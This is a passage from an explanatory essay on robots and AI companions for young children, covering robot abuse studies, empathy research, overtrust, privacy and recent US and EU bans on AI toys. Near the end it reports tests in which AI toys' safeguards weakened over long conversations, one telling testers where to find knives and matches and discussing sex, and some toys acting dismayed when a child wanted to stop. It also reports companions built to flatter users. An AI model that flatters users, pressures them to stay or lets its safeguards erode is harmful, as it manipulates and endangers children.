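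The researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so we can't tell from the study how common such behaviour is or whether it makes children crueller to people. But the study does show that a child can think a robot suffers and still hurt it. This weakens one possible defence of emotional deception, that a robot seeming to suffer will at least teach children to be gentle.

### The tortoise that hides

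Having the robot stop playing when a child mistreats it seems to work better, at least for discouraging mistreatment of that robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn* describes Shelly, a robot that researchers from Naver Labs and two South Korean universities presented in 2018. Shelly is large enough for five to seven children to play with at once. Its shell lights up and its limbs wiggle, but if a child hits, kicks or lifts the robot, it pulls in its head and limbs and stays still for 14 seconds. The researchers told children about this beforehand.

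The 14-second pause significantly reduced abuse compared with a version that never hid. When the researchers cut the pause to 7 seconds, abuse increased because children found the hiding rewarding. At 28 seconds, they got bored and left. So Pearson and Borenstein's suggestion can work, but the result depends on the length of the pause.

Reprimanding children looks less promising. Jason Choi of Naver Labs told IEEE Spectrum that verbal warnings and attempts to escape tend to make children more curious, and that warning sounds had not effectively reduced abuse of another Naver Labs robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* covered a Japanese attempt to help a robot get away. More recently, *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024) used a robot that shows anger, which is something like a reprimand. It focuses on the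 first abusive act by a single child, because abuse is very hard to stop once many children join in.

In her American Scientist essay, Pearson cites Shelly as the kind of robot that could arguably contribute to moral development. The experiment by Choi's team shows only that children hit Shelly less when hitting it interrupted their play. Choi believes they also learned not to abuse other robots, but his team did not test this.

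The other children may have taught a more useful lesson than Shelly did. When one child's hitting made Shelly stop, those who wanted to keep playing complained. Children who had met Shelly before told newcomers that it was a tortoise to pet and not to hit. Most of the two- to four-year-olds did not clearly understand that hitting it was wrong, and often went on until their parents told them to stop. Shelly could only make hitting less fun, while the parents and other children could explain the rule against it.

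### Practising virtue and nudging

Robert Sparrow has since argued, as Constantinescu and colleagues explain, that how people treat robots can reveal vice but not virtue. Someone who kicks a robot dog shows a cruel streak, whether or not the dog feels anything. But being kind to a robot is no sign of virtue, because a wise person would know that the robot does not benefit from kindness.

Constantinescu and colleagues answer that this may be true of adults but is too demanding for children. They follow Aristotle, who distinguished friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure, and on each friend's good character. A robot can't be a friend of the last kind, because it isn't a moral agent. Children are not yet full moral agents either, since they are still learning to deliberate about what to do. A girl who is gentle with a robot is therefore acquiring practical wisdom rather than failing to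 apply it. Even a friendship based on pleasure can help her practise goodwill and responsibility.

Constantinescu and colleagues compare robots with imaginary companions, which 65% of seven-year-olds in a 2004 study had had at some point. Children with such companions tend to be better at reasoning about other people's mental states, although it is unclear which causes which. Constantinescu and colleagues admit that a robot has a fixed appearance and many built-in responses, while an imaginary friend changes with the child. The AIBO study suggests that this difference matters a good deal, since children did much less pretending on the robot dog's behalf.

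Pearson and Borenstein attach conditions to their conclusion. Designers should not make a robot behave as if it returned a child's affection like a true friend, and the robot might tell the child what it can and cannot do. They also say that parents, developers and marketers should take the blame when an interaction goes wrong. A robot marketed as loving your child fails the first condition, so their case is stronger for a robot that a child builds or teaches than for many of the companions that businesses might want to sell.

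Borenstein and Arkin consider building robots that nudge people to be more caring or just, perhaps by offering encouragement or expressing disappointment. In one of their examples, a robot taps a working parent to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. The tap might startle the parent or seem like an accusation. It also goes beyond ordinary paternalism, which steers people for their own good, because it benefits the child rather than the parent.

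Borenstein and Arkin's two main objections to nudging are that it may manipulate rational agents and so fail to respect them, and that people could misuse it to influence votes or sell things. The first objection is weaker for young children, because adults have to steer them all the time, but the second is stronger, because a child is less able to notice what a company is doing. Borenstein and Arkin observe that a parent may offer a child a reward for behaving better but a stranger usually may not. A company that programs a robot's nudges is more like the stranger, even if the robot has lived with the family for years. In her essay, Pearson similarly accepts that parents and other caregivers nudge children, but wants careful regulation of anyone else who does.

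Nudging raises the problem of deception again. Borenstein and Arkin cite evidence that people are more likely to do what a robot asks if it displays emotion. A designer who wants a robot to teach kindness therefore has a reason to make it seem hurt or pleased. The robot in the television example partly avoids this problem because it nudges an adult, who can understand what it is and switch it off.

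### Do robots teach empathy?

Pashevich's review summarizes the evidence up to 2020. She searched an academic database for publications since 2010 on children, robots and empathy, found 62, and judged 12 relevant. Seven were optimistic about robots' influence on empathy, two were pessimistic, two said it could help or harm, and one took no position.

Counting the optimistic and pessimistic papers makes the case for robots look stronger than the evidence supports. Most of the optimistic papers came from people who were building robots to teach social skills or designing lessons around them, a source of bias Pearson and Borenstein had warned about in 2011. Sessions lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, sometimes repeated over a couple of weeks, and none of the 12 studies reliably tested for a lasting effect. Of the two pessimistic papers, one was theoretical and the other was Nomura's study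 of children who had already abused a robot.

Pashevich distinguishes cognitive empathy, understanding what others feel and why, from affective empathy, responding emotionally to those feelings. She thinks robots could in theory help with cognitive empathy but are unlikely to influence affective empathy, which depends heavily on how parents care for a child.

Even the evidence on cognitive empathy was weak. In one study, Cozmo, a small commercial robot, supposedly helped children get better at recognising emotions. Cozmo showed only joy at success and sadness at failure during their games, but the test used twenty different expressions on human faces. Pashevich concludes that Cozmo could not have taught them so many, and that children who study a robot's expressions learn to read robots. The Qrobot trial is consistent with this, since only the children who gave up the robot got better at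 reading emotions in pictures of eyes.

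## What design choices and rules would protect children?

Pearson and Borenstein's main rule for designers is that a robot should add to the care a child gets from people, not replace it. In American Scientist, Pearson traces this rule to her earlier work on older adults, in which she argued that a robot built as an assistant is less likely to isolate people.

### An adult close at hand

Most of the practical advice in the play paper follows from this rule. Pearson and Borenstein want a human caregiver to stay nearby to notice and respond if the robot upsets a child. The caregiver should know beforehand what reactions the robot tends to provoke. Any discipline from the robot must be harmless, like the pauses that Shelly the tortoise used.

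Pearson and Borenstein also want the child to do as much as she can. They compare a robot that helps too much to parents in cases of "vulnerable child syndrome", who protect a child so much that they hold her back. One remedy is to let the child choose between active and passive modes, so that a girl could have the robot fetch her ball when she is tired and steer it herself when she isn't. Play should also stay fairly open-ended. They cite the psychologist Laura Berk, who thinks rigid play limits creativity and that children need room to imagine things and learn to regulate themselves. A robot that runs the same quiz every afternoon would do badly by this standard, even if the child liked it.

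Keeping an adult nearby reduces one of the benefits Pearson and Borenstein hoped for, rest for tired caregivers. A mother who must be able to notice when the robot has frightened her son can read or make a phone call, but she can't sleep or go out. Pearson and Borenstein don't say how close the adult must be. If earshot is enough, the robot still gives her some rest, though rather less than the play paper suggests.

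Borenstein and colleagues, writing about robots in children's medicine, suggest designing a robot to work only when the main caregiver is nearby or has given it permission. The same restriction would suit a toy. But it would not detect whether the caregiver was paying attention, so a father absorbed in his phone would satisfy it.

### Trusting the machine too much

Adult supervision does little to protect a child if the adult defers to the robot. Borenstein and colleagues say that people overtrust a robot if they accept a risk because they think the robot can do something it can't, or accept too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it. They describe an experiment in which a mobile robot led people to a meeting room, sometimes after first taking them into the wrong room. In the emergency that followed, people kept following the robot even as its guidance got worse. Many said they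 did so because it knew more than they did or could not fail. In earlier virtual versions, most people who had seen the robot make a mistake refused to follow it.

Parents might similarly let a therapy robot set their daughter's routine even when she is plainly distressed, or choose a robot over a treatment that works better. This is inferred from how people behaved while walking through a building, but it seems plausible because parents hoping for a cure have more reason to believe in a robot than those people did.

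To keep users alert, a robot could have warning lights, vibrations, or a button that the user must press from time to time. Research on automation found that occasional mistakes also keep people alert, so a robot might be designed to fail on purpose. The timing of these failures matters a great deal, because a robotic exoskeleton that stops working before a child climbs a ladder may prevent a fall, but one that fails when she is halfway up will almost certainly injure her.

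In one study, people trusted a robot again after it apologised or promised to do better, even though the apology was only text on a screen. A talking toy that apologises for bad advice might likewise win back a child's trust without giving better advice the next time.

### Should a robot look human or have a gender?

In a 2014 article, Pearson and Borenstein ask whether a child's robot should look or act human, and whether it should be male or female. They thought we might also learn something from these questions about how people treat each other. For example, a company that makes its robot nanny female has to explain why it expects a nanny to be a woman.

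Designers have reason to be cautious about human features. According to Borenstein and colleagues, movable eyes and a humanlike voice encourage people to believe that a robot is like a person and will look after the child's welfare, which makes overtrust more likely. Unease about very humanlike robots may protect older children but not younger ones. The psychologist Kimberly Brink and her colleagues showed 240 people aged 3 to 18 either a machine-like robot or a very humanlike one. Children over about nine found the humanlike robot creepier, as adults do, but younger children did not. So a designer can't count on a five-year-old being put off by a very humanlike robot.

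Robohub's *Robots should not be gendered* takes the firmest position on gender. It argues that a robot can't have a gender in any meaningful sense, so giving it one can only be a way to deceive people. That goes too far, because a designer might also give a robot a gender to challenge a stereotype. In *Gendered Robots Can Change Children's Gender Stereotyping*, Song-Nichols and Young showed 45 children aged six to eight videos of cartoon robots, some of which did jobs that broke a stereotype, such as a female construction worker. As the title indicates, such robots can change what children think. But if a short video can weaken a stereotype, a female robot secretary could presumably strengthen one.

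Designers may not be able to leave gender out of a robot. MIT Media Lab's *Robots, gender, and the design of relational technology* points out that children will probably treat a robot as a girl if it acts like a stereotypical girl, whatever its makers call it. Designers therefore have to consider the robot's behaviour as well as its name and colour.

### Designing with parents, teachers and children

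Breazeal's Personal Robots Group at MIT thinks the people who will live with a robot should help settle such questions. In co-design, parents, teachers and children make decisions with the engineers, rather than only giving their opinions as in ordinary user research. The group used co-design for Tega, a fluffy blue robot that tells stories and plays word games with children aged four to six.

Many parents and teachers first assumed that Tega would be a teacher. When asked what they wanted, many preferred a companion closer to the child's own level. Teachers worried that children would see a robot teacher as competing with the human one, and that schools might one day replace human teachers with robots. The designers therefore gave Tega childlike phrases and had it get some answers wrong.

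Parents also wanted to join in. The group made a French game, and sixteen families tried it. The robot used only French words, while a parent pointed out new ones and asked the child to repeat them. Parents said that tablets, by contrast, shut them out. The game applies Pearson and Borenstein's rule, because it goes better when a parent is there.

Co-design helps less with emotional deception. The group argues that a parent may hide vegetables in a child's dinner but a food company may not do so on its own, and that parents should likewise have a say in whether a robot deceives their child. That seems fair, but the parents who helped design Tega are not the ones who would buy a finished product, and a company could hold a few workshops and then sell to thousands of families who had no say. Designers may also be tempted to strengthen a child's bond with the robot if they believe the bond causes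 learning. In an eight-week study of 49 children, those who felt closer to Tega scored higher on vocabulary and story recall, though perhaps children who were doing well simply liked the robot more.

### What a toy hears

Good design can't control what a company does with its recordings of children. Pearson's 2020 essay gives three examples from toys already on sale. Mattel's Hello Barbie sent children's speech to the company ToyTalk, which used it to improve speech recognition. Germany banned the doll My Friend Cayla in February 2017 as an illegal eavesdropping device. The same year, hackers accessed CloudPets' poorly protected data and could listen to two million voice recordings of children and their parents.

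Children can't give informed consent to any of this, so their parents consent for them. Pearson doubts this is enough, because parents who bought Hello Barbie or Cayla probably thought they were buying an engaging toy and may not have realised that the recordings could reveal when the house was empty or a child was alone. Friends and visitors whose voices the toy picks up haven't consented at all. Even families who read all of CloudPets' terms could have lost their recordings to hackers.

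Pearson worries that companies could exploit a child's attachment to a robot. Children playing games on Facebook had already spent hundreds of dollars without their parents' permission, and a robot friend might be more persuasive than a game.

Pearson does not want robots to stop listening altogether, because a child might tell one about neglect or abuse. A 2016 study by Cindy Bethel and colleagues suggested that children talk about bullying more readily to a robot interviewer. A robot that heard about neglect or abuse could alert a parent, guardian or social worker. Alerting a parent could make things worse if that parent is the abuser, and Pearson accepts that it will be hard to design a robot that passes information on only when it should.

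Pearson asks companies to say clearly what their robots can and cannot do, what data they collect, where they keep it and who can see it. She also wants engineers, companies and consumer groups to help policymakers write federal regulations and industry standards. Disclosure is the weaker of these two proposals because, as she points out, parents often don't understand what they are permitting.

### Data and disclosure rules

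American law addresses the concern about data better than the other concerns. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission tightened its rule under the act in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of it. They now need separate consent to share a child's data with third parties, unless the service depends on sharing it, and may not keep the data indefinitely. These requirements address much of Pearson's complaint about selling data, but they still rely on parents understanding what they agree to. They also don't stop companies from building toys that children find very hard to put down.

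California has gone further on disclosure with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which regulates companion chatbots starting January 1, 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Operators must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI. They must also warn that the chatbots may not suit some minors, and people injured by a violation can sue, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature. Disclosure may help a teenager, but it probably does much less for a four-year-old, as the study by Bartlett and colleagues suggests.

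In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that stops operators from giving known minors a chatbot that simulates companionship or claims human emotions, according to Hoodline's *Albany Moves To Pull Plug On Risky AI Chatbots For Kids* (2026). ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported the state's new restrictions in late October. The bill comes close to Pearson and Borenstein's condition that a robot should not act as if it returned a child's affection.

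### The bans on AI toys

Lawmakers became more worried about toys after testers got some of them to say alarming things. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a test of AI toys that included FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, Curio's plush rocket Grok, and the small robot Miko 3. Its researchers talked with the toys about dangerous objects and adult subjects, looked for parental controls, and said they had to leave. The toys' safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on. Kumma explained where to find knives and matches and discussed sex in detail, and some toys acted dismayed when the tester wanted to stop.

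Adults who try to make a toy say inappropriate things can show what it is capable of, but not how often a child would hear such things. The dismay the toy expresses when a child says goodnight matters more for Pearson and Borenstein's concerns, because a child can hear it without asking a strange question.

An analysis by the California State Assembly cited similar examples. It also relied on the case of a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot, though that case involved a teenager rather than a small child with a toy.

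In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots because he thought it might amount to a ban on children using them (DLA Piper, 2025). In September 2026, he approved a ban limited to toys. The law forbids anyone to make or sell a toy containing a companion chatbot until January 1, 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). As an ordinary California statute, it should take effect at the start of 2027. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on November 24, saying that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). The New York ban starts 90 days after signing, too late for the holiday season (Slashdot, *New York Bans AI Toys For 5 Years*, 2026).

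These bans address the concern about emotional dependence most directly. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes voice-activated speakers that do neither and are unlikely to stir a user's emotions. A new Moxie would almost certainly be illegal. PlayROB, the Austrian brick-placing robot, would be legal because it doesn't converse. CloudPets would also be legal because it only carried messages between people, even though its recordings leaked. The ban also doesn't cover toys that children already have.

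Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban would deny children technologies that might benefit them. Pearson and Borenstein's framework gives this objection some support. A talking robot that plays with a child who can't get to the park could count as a toy under the law, which covers any physical product designed for play by children under 16 and has no exception for therapy or research. If the ban removes that child's only playmate, it reduces her capability to play.

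Supporters reply that the ban is temporary. Ted Lempert of Children Now, the group that sponsored the bill, said in a California State Senate release that the ban would give the state time to get safety standards right. That is a decent argument for most children, who have other things to play with. But good standards require studies of how children live with these robots, and a ban on making them could delay those studies. An exception for supervised research and therapy would have had few drawbacks.

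Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) favours a public health approach that would address manipulation and damage to children's social development as well as harmful content. It blames companies that profit from engagement and so design companions to flatter users and seem human. Congress has moved more slowly than the states. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a federal bill on AI toys, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* calls for the proposed GUARD Act, which would keep emotionally immersive AI companions away from minors nationwide.

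### Europe's rules on manipulation and toy safety

The European Union's AI Act most directly addresses Pearson's fear of exploitation. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, if the system seriously distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would clearly cover a toy that urged a child to climb a bookcase. It might not cover the kind of sales Pearson had in mind, such as a toy talking a child into a ten-euro upgrade, because the harm may be too small to count.

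The EU's new toy safety regulation, in force since January 2026, requires manufacturers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. This requirement could cover emotional dependence without banning any kind of toy, which fits Pearson and Borenstein's case-by-case approach to judging robots. But most of the regulation's requirements apply only from August 2030, five months before California's ban expires.
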